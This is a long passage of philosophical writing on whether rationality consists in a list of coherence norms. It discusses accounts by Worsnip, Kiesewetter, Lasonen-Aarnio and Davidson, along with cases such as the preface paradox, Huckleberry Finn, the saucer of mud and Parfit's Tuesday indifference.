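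The account is strongest here because it explains why means-end coherence governs intentions but not wishes. Unlike an intention, a wish can survive your openly admitting that you will do nothing about it. Worsnip treats cyclical preferences similarly. A philosopher deciding how to spend his Saturday may prefer writing an article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and television to writing, so long as he compares only two options at a time. When he considers all three together, he will feel pressure to change at least one of these preferences, or else they were never his preferences all things considered.

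Akrasia is a harder case, because people seem quite able to think "I ought to give most of my income to charity, and I'm not going to" while fully aware of both attitudes. Worsnip could deny that they really believe they ought to, or deny that akrasia is incoherent, but he finds both options too drastic. He proposes instead that incoherence comes in degrees. Believing that you ought to do something involves some disposition to intend it, but the disposition is weak and other things can block it, so akrasia is only mildly incoherent. This lets enkrasia remain a coherence norm. But the norms on the list simply forbid combinations of attitudes, so a defender of the list who accepts the proposal must either let norms vary in strength or say how much incoherence it takes to break one.

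Daoust challenges the account with a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The two psychologists described a woman named Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet even when participants had to compare only these two descriptions, more than 80 per cent chose the second. They were aware of their judgments and showed no sign of wanting to revise them.

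Worsnip could say that the participants did not have the credences they reported. He insists that his claims concern what counts as having an attitude, and so don't rule out any particular observations. But the participants understood the word "likely" and gave a straightforward answer. He could also say that something blocked their disposition to revise, as in akrasia. But if most people fail to show a disposition in the conditions that are supposed to trigger it, we need some independent reason to believe they have it. His remaining option is to drop the probability rule from the list, which would surprise most people who draw up such lists.

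It is also unclear whether the disposition explains the incoherence or the reverse. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* points out that someone who notices that two of her beliefs are contradictory reasons her way to dropping one, apparently because she sees that they can't both be true. This differs from mere association, as when the thought of snow reminds her of Christmas. If her awareness of the incoherence explains the disposition, the disposition can't be what makes her incoherent. Worsnip replies to a related charge of circularity that we can describe the disposition without using the word "coherence". We can, but that doesn't explain why people have the disposition. In a later book he claims only that all and only incoherent attitudes involve it, which would make it a good test of incoherence.

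Lee draws a more radical conclusion from similar material, that the so-called requirements are not norms but standards for having the attitudes at all (Davidson makes a related claim). Someone who says "I promise" with an obvious wink and then fails to turn up has not broken a promise, because she never made one. Likewise, on Lee's view, someone who openly announces that she won't make the call has broken no norm, because she doesn't intend to make it. The view fits less well when someone does intend to make the call but avoids thinking about it. Something still seems to have gone wrong, and Lee has to explain the fault without a norm of coherence.

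### Attitudes that could all fit the world

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* bases its explanation on what attitudes are about. A belief fits the world when it is true, and an intention fits when the person carries it out. A person is coherent with respect to some of the attitudes she has and lacks if there is a logically possible world in which she still has and lacks those same attitudes, and those she has all fit.

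Ruth's case shows why the definition needs both conditions. In any world where she sails to the wedding and is right that she will sail only if she now intends to buy the sealant, she intends to buy it. But Ruth, as described, has no such intention, so no world meets both conditions, and she is incoherent. The student who hasn't yet formed an intention to hand in her final paperwork is coherent, because in some world she forms it later and gets her doctorate. The awkward wording of the means-end norm now follows from the definition.

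Broome's restriction on closure also follows from the definition, without any appeal to clutter. Suppose someone believes p, and believes that if p then q, but doesn't believe q. Both beliefs could be true without her believing q, so she is coherent. But suppose she also cares whether q, in the sense that she wants to believe q if and only if it is true. In any world where her two beliefs are true, q is also true, so she gets what she wants only if she believes q. She doesn't believe it, so she is incoherent.

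The account may also forbid too much. A guest can want to leave a party because she has to get up early and want to stay because she is having fun. No world satisfies both desires, yet she is coherent. The paper answers that these desires serve her desires for rest and for fun, which could both be satisfied in some world. If she wanted both to stay and to leave for their own sake, all things considered, the account would count her as incoherent, which seems right.

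Akrasia is a worse problem. If I believe that I ought to apologise and have no intention of doing so, my belief may still be true. One of the paper's replies is to take enkrasia off the list, because an akratic person presents an intelligible picture of the world and of what she will do in it, and because philosophers disagree about what an all-things-considered "ought" means. The alternative is to hold that believing you ought to do something includes intending to do it. It would then be impossible to have the belief without the intention, and someone who intended the opposite would have contradictory intentions. But the first reply removes a norm that is central for Broome, and the second denies that people ever knowingly fail to intend what they think they ought to do.

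The definition itself has to change for credences, because a credence of 0.7 can be closer to or further from the truth but can't be true or false. Even the coherent pair of 0.5 in p and 0.5 in not-p fits no world perfectly. The paper therefore calls a set of credences incoherent if some other set would be more accurate whatever the world was like. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.4 in not-p, and we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, where the right credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. Your inaccuracy is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 if p is true, and 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 if p is false. Credences of 0.65 in p and 0.35 in not-p would be more accurate either way, with inaccuracies of 0.245 and 0.845.

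This gives the right verdict, and theorems extend it to every set of credences that breaks the probability rules. But the original idea was that incoherent attitudes can't all succeed, and the new one is that some alternative is sure to do better. The paper suggests treating the first as a special case of the second, with incoherence always relative to "some relevant alternative". The account still needs to specify which alternatives are relevant for beliefs, intentions and preferences, and whether one principle selects them all.

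### Intentions as beliefs

Cognitivism about practical rationality is a more modest attempt to unify part of the list. It tries to derive the norms on intention from the norms on belief. In its simplest form, it rests on the claim that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. It is most successful at explaining why intentions must be consistent. If you intend to smoke and intend not to, you believe both that you will and that you won't, which the consistency norm on belief already forbids.

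Brunero sets out the corresponding derivation for means-end coherence with a trip to New York, and it applies equally to Ruth:

1. Ruth intends to sail to the wedding, so she believes that she will.
2. She believes that she will sail only if she now intends to buy the sealant.
3. Closure forbids her to hold both beliefs without also believing that she intends to buy the sealant.

If Ruth gives up the belief that she will sail, she also gives up the intention, and if she gives up her belief about the means, the norm no longer applies to her. If she keeps both beliefs, she must come to believe that she intends to buy the sealant. But she could believe this falsely, and she would then satisfy closure and still be means-end incoherent, because means-end coherence requires the intention. Kieran Setiya has tried to close this gap by arguing that a false belief about one's own intentions is itself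 irrational in this setting, but Bratman and Brunero think the gap remains.

The starting claim is also doubtful. A man may intend to lift a heavy log off his porch without having a view about whether he will succeed. Gilbert Harman, who defends the claim, says that such a man intends only to try. Brunero replies with a case in which the man believes that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, but doesn't intend to bend them. He is surely means-end incoherent. But he knows that he can try to lift it with straight legs, because he did so last time and failed. If he intends only to try, he lacks no intention that he thinks he needs, so the cognitivist has to count him as coherent. Harman's defence therefore leaves the cognitivist unable to explain the means-end norm, which the claim about intention was supposed to explain.

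Wallace's version needs only the weaker claim that to intend something you must believe it possible. A traveller who intends to go to New York but doesn't intend to buy a ticket believes that she can go, and that she can go only if she intends to buy a ticket. If she is minimally self-aware, she also believes that she doesn't intend to buy one. Wallace says these three beliefs are inconsistent. Brunero answers that the second is really the belief that she can't go without intending to buy a ticket, which is compatible with the other two. Similarly, it is consistent to believe that Hank can go to Nashville, that he can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, and that he isn't going to Tennessee.

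Brunero thinks that a repaired version might show that every means-end incoherent person also has incoherent beliefs. He still denies that those beliefs explain what is wrong with means-end incoherence, partly because the same approach can't explain closely related norms on intention. Even if cognitivism succeeded, it could at most shorten the list of norms. It doesn't explain what the norms on belief have in common, and it is hard to see how it could explain practical akrasia as incoherence among beliefs.

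### Incoherence and reasons

Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have views related to Kolodny's idea that an incoherent person always has some attitude that goes against her reasons. For Kiesewetter, attitudes are incoherent when the combination guarantees such a failure, whatever the person's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of contradictory beliefs, since no body of evidence could sufficiently support both p and not-p. Kiesewetter's version explains why we can spot incoherence from the pattern of someone's attitudes alone. It also keeps incoherence distinct from ordinary failures to respond to reasons, because the form of most bad beliefs doesn't guarantee that anything is wrong.

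Lord's account even handles akrasia, which was a problem for Worsnip's account and the one in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*. If you believe that you ought to apologise but don't intend to, Lord argues, then either you lack sufficient reason for the belief, in which case the belief is at fault, or your reasons for it are also decisive reasons to intend to apologise. The second half of this argument assumes that evidence never permits a belief without requiring it, which many epistemologists would dispute.

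This approach runs into trouble when a person's reasons permit each attitude by itself, as in Broome's earlier example of the trip to Paris. The same can happen with means and ends. Suppose your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket but don't require it, and your evidence supports believing that you must get on your bike to go. You intend to go and have this belief, but you don't intend to get on the bike. Each of these is fine by itself, but together they are means-end incoherent. Credences raise the same problem. Your evidence might permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in p, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in not-p. If you pick 0.61 for p and 0.4 for not-p, each credence is permitted, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 1.01.

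Kolodny and Lord reply that adopting an end changes your reasons. Once you have decided to go to the supermarket, you have decisive reason to get on the bike. If this holds only for ends that you were permitted to adopt, Jo does not acquire a reason to use the cleaver. But you can drop the trip without losing anything, so it is odd that merely choosing it would give you a decisive reason. Kiesewetter appeals instead to the waste that comes from keeping intentions you won't carry out. This explanation works better for Ruth, with her sandpaper, than for someone who intends to go shopping and forgets about it ten minutes later. For credences, one can deny that evidence is ever permissive, or say that it supports a single imprecise credence covering 0.6 to 0.61, so there are no separate numbers to mismatch.

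Kolodny has used this approach to argue for a stronger claim, which Broome calls "the myth theory", that there are no separate requirements of coherence at all. In 2005 he still accepted a core of requirements related to enkrasia and thought the others might reduce to it, but he denied that we necessarily have reason to comply with them. He later explained incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons, without relying on even that core. As Daoust reports his argument, a person can be perfectly coherent and wrong about everything, so it is hard to see why coherence should matter in itself. Coherence also seems to play no part in deliberation. When Ruth wonders whether to buy the sealant, she thinks about the boat, her sister and the shop's opening hours, and she would be strangely self-absorbed if she thought about whether her attitudes were coherent.

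The point about deliberation is persuasive but doesn't settle the matter. People can break rules they rarely think about, as speakers do when they make grammatical mistakes. Kolodny's conclusion also requires that reasons explain every case of incoherence, and they may not explain the supermarket case. If they don't, some incoherent people have violated something other than their reasons, which is all that defenders of separate requirements claim.

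Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also starts from reasons but gives up the guarantee. A pool manager might test a would-be lifeguard in a simulation so realistic that the candidate takes it for a real pool. If a swimmer seems to be drowning and the candidate doesn't move, he ignores no real reason to jump in, because nobody is in danger. He still fails the test, because he would also stand still at a real pool. No human being could be disposed to respond to real drownings but not to perfect imitations of them.

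Lasonen-Aarnio treats incoherence similarly. From the inside, a false belief that you ought to apologise works just like a true one. Someone who ignores it may happen to do the right thing, but the same disposition would lead her to ignore a real and obvious reason on another day. Akrasia is the case this account explains best, though it is the weak point of many others. To explain means-end coherence, Lasonen-Aarnio also assumes that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. To keep track of this, people need to intend the means they believe necessary for their ends, and they can't do so only when their ends are good.

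On this view, coherence is a by-product of being good at responding to reasons. The merely permitted trip to the supermarket is again the hard case, since someone might be means-end incoherent only about ends of that kind and still do everything she ought to do. Lasonen-Aarnio answers much as Kolodny and Lord do, that choosing one of several permitted options tips the balance of reasons in its favour, so all three depend on that claim. She also accepts that the faults we call incoherence differ from other faults only in how glaring they are. If so, we shouldn't expect a sharp line between the two, or an exactly correct list of coherence norms.

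### Whom a unifier would help

Suppose that joint satisfiability, suitably repaired, were correct. A defender of the list view could use it to test each candidate norm. She could also work out norms for attitudes that nobody has considered, once she knew what it takes for them to fit the world. She might even replace the list with one line, "have only attitudes that could all fit the world without your changing them". Someone could apply this line without already knowing which combinations of attitudes are rational, which is not true of "be rational". But being rational would then consist in satisfying this principle, and the list of familiar norms would only record what follows from it.

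An explanation in terms of reasons would help a defender of the list less. If Kiesewetter is right, the list could still separate coherent people from incoherent ones, but only by cataloguing signs that someone has mishandled their reasons. A person's reasons depend on their circumstances, which the list was supposed to let us ignore. Lasonen-Aarnio's account doesn't guarantee exact sorting either.

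That would support the interlinking view only if the deeper facts concerned engagements, and the accounts here mostly concern beliefs, intentions and reasons. Kiesewetter's point about waste comes closest to engagements, because Ruth wastes the month of evenings she has put into the boat by keeping her intention. Someone who holds the interlinking view would want to know why those evenings mattered.

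Perhaps no single feature unites the norms. Daoust thinks the search for one is probably too ambitious, and suggests that one group of norms might rest on immunity to sure losses while others have a different source. A list with several sources could still be finite, but its defender would need an account of each source and some reason to think she had found them all.

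## Incoherent but rational, coherent but senseless

A list of norms could correctly classify everyone as rational or irrational even if no principle unified the norms. A critic who wants to refute the sorting claim, and the identity claim with it, needs an example of someone who breaks a norm without being irrational, or someone who satisfies every norm but is still irrational.

### A book with a mistake in it

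*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes an author who believes every claim in the body of his book. Readers have found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one contains at least one false claim. He has good grounds for each of these beliefs, but they can't all be true, and he knows it.

Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Believing that the book is free of error would be rash, but a 63 per cent chance of a mistake is hardly enough to justify believing outright that it contains one. With 500 such claims, the chance of a mistake is over 99 per cent, and the author has slightly better grounds for saying in the preface that the book contains a mistake than for making any single claim in it.

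He does not break belief consistency as the table states it, because no claim in the book directly contradicts the preface. But closure leads him to a contradiction. He believes the first claim, p, and the second, q. He also believes the truism that if p, then if q, then both p and q. Applying closure twice, he must believe "p and q" or give up one of these beliefs. If he keeps them and does the same for each remaining claim, he ends up believing that every claim in the book is true, which does contradict the preface. Broome restricts closure to questions the thinker cares about, but that doesn't prevent the contradiction, since authors care whether their books contain mistakes.

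Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, considers which beliefs the preface writer could give up. Dropping the preface would be dogmatic, dropping a few of the claims would be arbitrary, and dropping all of them would be far too sceptical. Dropping only the false ones would be ideal, but the writer can't tell which they are. Makinson accepts that each belief is rational and denies that the whole set is. He admits the perhaps unwelcome implication that the writer must change his beliefs to have a rational set of them.

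A defender of the list could agree with Makinson, but another of Littlejohn's cases makes this hard to maintain. You receive 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death, and you are 95 per cent confident of each report. You should expect about five errors. You may still believe each letter, because if we could believe only what we were certain of, we could believe very little. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter is wrong. Now your beliefs can't all be true, and a consistency norm requires you to abandon some of them. Yet your confidence in each letter should rise from 95 to 99 per cent. It would be strange if you could believe the letters while expecting five errors but not after learning that there was only one.

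One reply is to talk only about credences instead of beliefs. An author who has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 claims and 0.63 in there being a mistake satisfies the rules of probability, so nothing is wrong with the author. Littlejohn answers that belief has a role that confidence can't fill. If your uncle was one of 1,000 prisoners in a yard and 999 of them attacked a guard, you can be 99.9 per cent confident that he took part, but it would be unreasonable to blame him on those grounds alone. A letter from an aunt who saw him do it could justify blaming him, even if it left you less confident. If Littlejohn is right, people have beliefs as well as credences, and the list needs a norm for beliefs.

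*Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) defines coherence in a way that allows some inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a person gains R points for each true belief and loses W points for each false one, with W larger than R. Her beliefs are coherent if no other set of beliefs would score at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Believing both p and not-p always scores R − W, which is worse than believing neither, so direct contradictions are still incoherent. But suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race. If she believes of each runner that he will lose, two of these beliefs will be true and one false, for a total of 2R − W. When W is less than 2R, this is better than having none of the three beliefs, even though they can't all be true.

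Easwaran proves more generally that, if every possible situation has a probability above zero, a person is coherent in this sense when she believes exactly those propositions whose probability is above W/(R + W). If a false belief is 49 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 98 per cent, and the author of the 500-claim book may believe every claim in it and the preface as well.

This is the best repair available. It saves the sorting claim from the preface paradox, with the moderate drawback that whether someone is coherent now depends on how much she minds being wrong. In the race, a person for whom W is more than 2R should hold none of the three beliefs, so the same beliefs can be coherent in one person and incoherent in another. A defender can treat minding error as one more attitude, but the list was attractive partly because we could spot incoherence in a person's beliefs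 without asking about anything else.

Others deny that the author's beliefs are inconsistent. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that ordinary people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, which guide them in different contexts. A man who has read that his gym classes are off because of severe weather walks to the gym anyway, and slaps his forehead when he finds it closed, because in some sense he already believed that it would be. Lai thinks that the consistency norm presupposes a single unified system of beliefs, which ordinary authors don't have, and that an ideal author with everything in view would have no grounds for the preface. The second claim seems wrong. Even if she perfectly recalled 100 claims, each 99 per cent likely, the chance that they were all true would still be 37 per cent. Lai points out that the preface would be absurd in a book of only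 two assertions, but the chance that both were true would then be 98 per cent, which explains the absurdity without any appeal to memory.

Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, also holds that the author's beliefs are consistent. The argument relies on sensitivism, the theory that what a person believes depends on the context. This defense keeps the consistency norm but requires a contested theory of belief. A third option, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John MacFarlane, is that structural and substantive rationality conflict here. On this view, the author is incoherent but has responded well to his evidence, so the list captures only one of the two things we assess when we ask whether he is rational.

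### Acting well against one's own judgement

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of his town, and he comes to believe that he is wronging Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in. He sets out to do so, but when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't go through with it. He gets rid of them by leading them to think his father is aboard with smallpox. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

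Huck violates enkrasia, and nearly every reader is glad he does. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, saw it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, with all the reasoning on the side of the bad morality. Nomy Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. Huck has spent days talking with Jim and has come to see him as a person much like himself. On her reading, Huck is responding to the reasons that really count, though he could not state them and would reject them if someone else did.

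That would make Huck admirable, but it doesn't settle whether he is rational. Arpaly addresses that question with the case of Emily, who has always judged that she ought to get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she grows restless and sad, because the research doesn't use her talents and the people who thrive there are nothing like her. She notices all this but leaves it out when she deliberates about her career. One day she quits on impulse, calling herself lazy and irrational. Arpaly concludes that people are sometimes more rational in acting against their best judgement than they would be in following it.

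A defender of the list can fairly reply that "more rational" is a comparison. Emily may have been more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying, but still not fully rational. Wide-scope enkrasia did not require her to stay, because she could also have satisfied it by revising her judgement. A fully rational Emily would have left believing that she ought to leave. Enkrasia can therefore be necessary for full rationality even if both Huck and Emily did the best thing open to them at the time.

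But if Emily had stayed, and everything else in her mind had been in order, she would have satisfied every norm on the list. By leaving, she violates one. Anyone who thinks being rational is just satisfying the norms must therefore conclude, wrongly, that she would have been more rational to stay. The defender can say that Emily is less coherent but more responsive to her reasons, but this again makes coherence only part of what we mean by rationality. So Arpaly's case is a stronger objection to the identity claim than to enkrasia.

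Another way out in Huck's case is that his "ought" may mean only "what respectable people in my town expect", which would make him like the guest who leaves before the speeches. Twain gives this reading some support, since Huck soon decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest, but it fits less well with how miserable Huck feels. It doesn't help with Emily, because her judgement is about what she ought to do with her life, all things considered.

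### When the norms collide

Heinzelmann argues that someone could be unable to satisfy all of the norms at once. In the example, enkrasia and persistence of intention conflict for a dieter whose boss has invited her to a banquet. The argument uses Broome's versions of both norms and runs as follows.

1. At lunchtime the dieter has to choose two courses or three. She believes that she ought to skip dessert and that it is up to her. Enkrasia requires her, while she believes this, to intend to skip it. She gives in to temptation and orders it, so she now intends to have dessert.
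2. Changing the order would waste time and be rude to her host. She therefore also believes that she ought not to consider the matter again. She intends not to, as enkrasia requires.
3. Nothing happens during the afternoon to cancel her intention. Broome's persistence norm requires that, if she intended at lunchtime to have dessert, then at dinner she either intends to have it or considers whether to.
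4. By dinner she can't change what she intended at lunchtime, so the requirement detaches, as Broome accepts. She must now intend to have dessert or consider whether to.
5. She still has both of her lunchtime beliefs, so enkrasia requires her to intend to skip dessert and to leave the question closed.

If she leaves the question closed, persistence requires her to intend to have dessert, while enkrasia requires her to intend to skip it. Intention consistency forbids her to intend both.

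The last step has a small gap. Enkrasia requires only that she intend not to consider the question, so she would still satisfy all of the norms if she considered it by accident, though a defender of the list should be embarrassed to depend on such a lapse. The larger gap is that she can escape by giving up either of her beliefs about what she ought to do. Heinzelmann rules this out by supposing that she has evidence for both, from the nutritional information on the menu and her host's expectant look. Broome thinks that rationality requires us to believe what we have evidence for, so it would forbid her to give up either belief. Enkrasia and persistence therefore conflict only when combined with a norm about evidence, which a strict list of coherence norms does not contain. The strict list allows her to be rational by believing something against her evidence, which is also an uncomfortable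 result.

The obvious repair is to apply persistence only to intentions formed without violating a norm. Heinzelmann considers a version of this and objects with a case of Bratman's. A man irrationally chooses one concert over another, sets off, stops to reconsider, and decides to carry on because he is now closer to the one he chose. Carrying on seems rational, and the repaired norm permits it. The repaired norm doesn't require him to carry on, but neither does the original once he has reconsidered. So the objection seems to fail, and the dieter is free to drop the intention, because forming it violated enkrasia.

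Agamemnon is a harder case, because he need not have violated any norm beforehand. He believes that, all things considered, he ought to sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess, and also that he ought not to. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because "I ought not to do it" means that doing it is forbidden, while the negation of "I ought to do it" is only that doing it isn't required. If he keeps both beliefs, enkrasia requires him to intend to sacrifice her and to intend not to, which intention consistency forbids.

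Heinzelmann shows that exempting people from enkrasia whenever they believe they face such a dilemma would exempt too many. A woman believes that she ought to volunteer for Médecins Sans Frontières and also that she ought not to, because she ought to volunteer for Amnesty International instead. She puts off deciding, and meanwhile tags along with a friend to a dubious local charity that gives its volunteers free cake. She seems irrational because she isn't doing what she thinks she ought to do. If she had skipped one charity to work for the other, she would not seem irrational. The two cases differ in what she does instead and why, which the exemption ignores.

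The alternative is to add a norm against believing that you ought to do each of two incompatible things. Heinzelmann reports that Broome accepts this norm and its implication that someone like Agamemnon cannot be rational while he has both beliefs. This position is consistent, but it builds a view about ethics into the list. Many philosophers think that there are real moral dilemmas, and that someone in one may be right to believe that he is. People were supposed to be able to use the list without settling whether such dilemmas exist. It is also hard to see what mistake Agamemnon has made in his thinking if his evidence supports both beliefs. If he is rational, the sorting claim is false for any list that contains both enkrasia and intention consistency. The agency claim still holds in its looser form, because a man torn between two duties still has beliefs and intentions, most of which fit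 together.

### A saucer of mud and a house full of radios

Easwaran's norm also counts some odd sets of beliefs as coherent. Someone who believes exactly what would be true in any possible situation, however far-fetched, is coherent, because no other set of beliefs could score as well if that situation were real. Easwaran allows that rationality may require more than coherence. Someone who formed beliefs this way would be neglecting her evidence, as the man with the glass of petrol does. Other coherent people seem to go wrong even with all their facts right.

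In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says it isn't for anything. He doesn't enjoy the smell, he isn't making a pot or winning a bet, and the mud has no meaning for him.

He could easily satisfy all six norms in the table. He intends to have a saucer of mud by noon, believes that he will have one only if he now intends to go down to the river, and intends to go. He has no contradictory beliefs or intentions, doesn't waver, draws the conclusions he needs, and doesn't believe that he ought to be doing anything else. Yet we can't make sense of what he is trying to do. We don't know whether he would still have what he wanted if the mud dried, or whether a spoonful would do, or a saucer of mud that belonged to his neighbour. For most projects, we could work out the answers from the reason for wanting the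 thing. Here we could only ask him, and he would have no basis for an answer.

One might add a norm that forbids wanting something for its own sake without believing that it is good in some way. This is a proper schema, and the man as described violates it. But he can satisfy it by coming to believe that having mud in saucers is good. If he can't say what is good about it, he is no easier to understand than before. To exclude him, the norm would have to require a belief that makes sense of the want, and nobody could apply that norm by looking only at the form of his attitudes.

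Anscombe herself doubts that there could be such a man. She thinks that someone who says "I merely want this" but can't describe the thing as desirable in any way has deprived the word "want" of its sense. A defender of the list can similarly say that either the man finds something appealing about mud that he hasn't told us, or he doesn't really want it.

Warren Quinn's case, from "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), is harder to dismiss in this way, because someone could surely be in the state he describes. A man is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. If a radio is on a high shelf, he fetches a chair, and if its batteries are dead, he buys new ones. Quinn was arguing against the view that a desire is merely a disposition to act and that such a disposition gives a person some reason to act on it. Quinn thinks the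 man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio.

The radio man's plans can be fully coherent. When he intends to turn on the radio in the kitchen, he intends the means and never also intends to leave it off. Just by watching him, we could predict his behavior better than we can predict most people's. But we still wouldn't understand why he turns on radios, because his disposition to do so doesn't explain what he sees in it.

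It isn't obvious that Quinn's man is irrational, since people hum, kick stones and step on dry leaves for no particular reason, and nobody minds. But they usually enjoy these things a little, and they stop when something matters more. Quinn's man gets nothing out of turning on radios, and may spend an afternoon and a week's wages on it. A defender of the reduction could call his condition a compulsion and say that the norms apply only to real intentions. That would be plausible if he had a tic, but he takes steps towards his end, such as buying batteries, and so his behaviour has the organisation that Bratman's account leads us to expect of intentions. If it still doesn't amount to intending, then intending must involve something besides that organisation, such as seeing some point in what one does.

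### Pain on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he will care about it as much as anyone would. His only reason for choosing the agony is that it will be on a Tuesday.

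Someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can still have coherent preferences. Suppose he scores each future pain by how bad it will be, multiplies the score by zero if the pain falls on a future Tuesday, and adds up the results. An operation that scores 90 on Tuesday then counts for nothing, while one that scores 5 on Wednesday counts for 5. If he always prefers the lower total, his preferences can't form a cycle, because no total is lower than itself. If he uses expected totals when he is uncertain, he also satisfies the usual rules for choice under risk. He books the Tuesday operation and arranges a lift to the hospital, so he is means-end coherent too.

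Unlike the man with the mud, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has an intelligible reason for much of what he does. He avoids pain on Wednesdays because it hurts. We stop understanding him because he doesn't count that as a reason to avoid pain due on a Tuesday.

A promising addition is a norm against preferences that you expect to reverse. He would violate it, because on Monday he would pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay a great deal more to move it back. But anyone who books a dentist's appointment knowing that she will want to postpone it on the day would violate it too. The norm also seems to misidentify what is wrong with his preferences. If he had to make a final choice on Sunday and could never revise it, the choice would be just as bizarre, though no later reversal could cost him anything.

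A norm that required equal concern for every part of one's future would make the many people who mind tomorrow's pain more than next year's irrational. The norm could instead forbid only arbitrary distinctions between times, but we can tell which distinctions are arbitrary only by knowing what the times mean to the person. A widow may want her operation on any day except the anniversary of her husband's death, and a religious man may treat the sabbath differently from the rest of the week. Their preferences have the same form as the Tuesday man's, so "make no arbitrary distinctions" is no more a schema than "believe what your evidence supports".

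Sharon Street defends the man by arguing, roughly, that Parfit leaves out most of the psychology such a person would need, and that once we fill it in, we may find him very strange but not mistaken. Her argument lets a defender of the list accept that he is rational, but it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Parfit that the day of the week plainly has no bearing on whether agony is worth avoiding.

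### What the replies cost

Adding norms is a natural response to all three men. Broome already adds one about basing, to fault people who stop believing that they ought to do something merely because they don't intend to do it. Verdejo (2017), in *Coherence Without Rationality, Rationality Without Coherence*, objects that anyone who adds such a norm has tacitly admitted that coherence isn't enough. That is right, but the list view in its general form also allows norms that aren't about coherence, provided they are general and finite in number. A norm about basing meets those conditions, but the norms that would exclude the mud and the Tuesdays don't seem to, because they depend on what particular things are worth wanting.

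A defender could instead add norms about the content of attitudes to the list. Verdejo suggests that certain attitudes may be rational in themselves, such as the desire for one's own survival. But his own example shows how contestable such norms would be. A parent who reasons that the family badly needs the money from a life insurance policy may come to want not to survive. Verdejo's suggestion implies that this parent has become less rational, but many people would find the desire tragic and entirely understandable.

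The second reply is to call the defect something else. Broome can say of the Tuesday man, as he could of the man in the garage, that he is rational but responds badly to his reasons. This protects the list from all three cases, but it gives up the claim to capture what most people mean by "irrational". Someone who holds the interlinking view can accept the remaining claim, that coherence norms capture coherence. The new label also fits the Tuesday man better than the man with the mud. The Tuesday man ignores pain, which is a reason against the operation. But if the river is close and the afternoon free, there may be no reason against having a saucer of mud, so it is less clear which reason the other man is failing to respond to. His trouble is that he has no reason in favour of having it, so neither we nor he can see the trip to the river as part of anything.

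A defender who denies that the cases are possible gives up the most, though this looks like the safest reply. If nobody could really want a saucer of mud in the way described, there is no coherent but senseless person to refute the sorting claim. But the man's supposed attitudes satisfy every norm. If they still aren't real wants and intentions, then satisfying the norms isn't enough for having a mind, and the agency claim is false unless the list includes a condition about seeing some point in what one wants. The sorting claim would also be safe only because we had checked whether a person's wants made sense before counting them as attitudes.

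## Davidson: to describe an act is to show how it is rational

Whether the man with the saucer of mud really wants anything depends on what it takes to want something. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) worked on that question for about forty years. He held that describing what someone does as an action requires showing what made it reasonable from her point of view, and that we can credit her with beliefs and desires only if we find her largely rational. If he is right, we have to treat people as rational in order to find out what they think and do, so we can't wait until afterward to ask whether they are rational.

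### One event under several descriptions

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson imagines a man who flips a switch, lights up the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* presents this as one event with several true descriptions. What the man did was intentional under the description "lighting the room" but not under "alerting the prowler".

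Davidson explains the difference by what he calls a primary reason, which is a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, together with a belief that this act, under a particular description, is of that kind. The man wants to do something that will light the room, and he believes that flipping the switch will do it. He has no such pair of attitudes about prowlers. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci reports that Davidson also counts urges, so the favourable attitude needn't be a considered desire.

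Giving the primary reason changes how we describe the act. Someone who sees a man's finger press a piece of plastic, and then learns what he wanted and believed, can say that he was lighting his room. She also now knows what he saw in doing it. Davidson calls explaining an act this way "rationalising" it, by which he doesn't mean making excuses for it.

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) discusses an example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, walks back, and returns the branch to the spot where he tripped on it. Everything he did was still reasonable given what he wanted and believed at the time. He left the tram because he wanted to get back to the park, and he pulled the branch out of the hedge because he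 had come to think it was dangerous there.

If we asked this man why he got off the tram, he would talk about the branch, not about his beliefs and desires. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks Davidson's account has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. A Davidsonian can answer that the man mentions the branch because he believes it is dangerous, and that he would have got off the tram even if that belief had been false.

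### Acting on a reason

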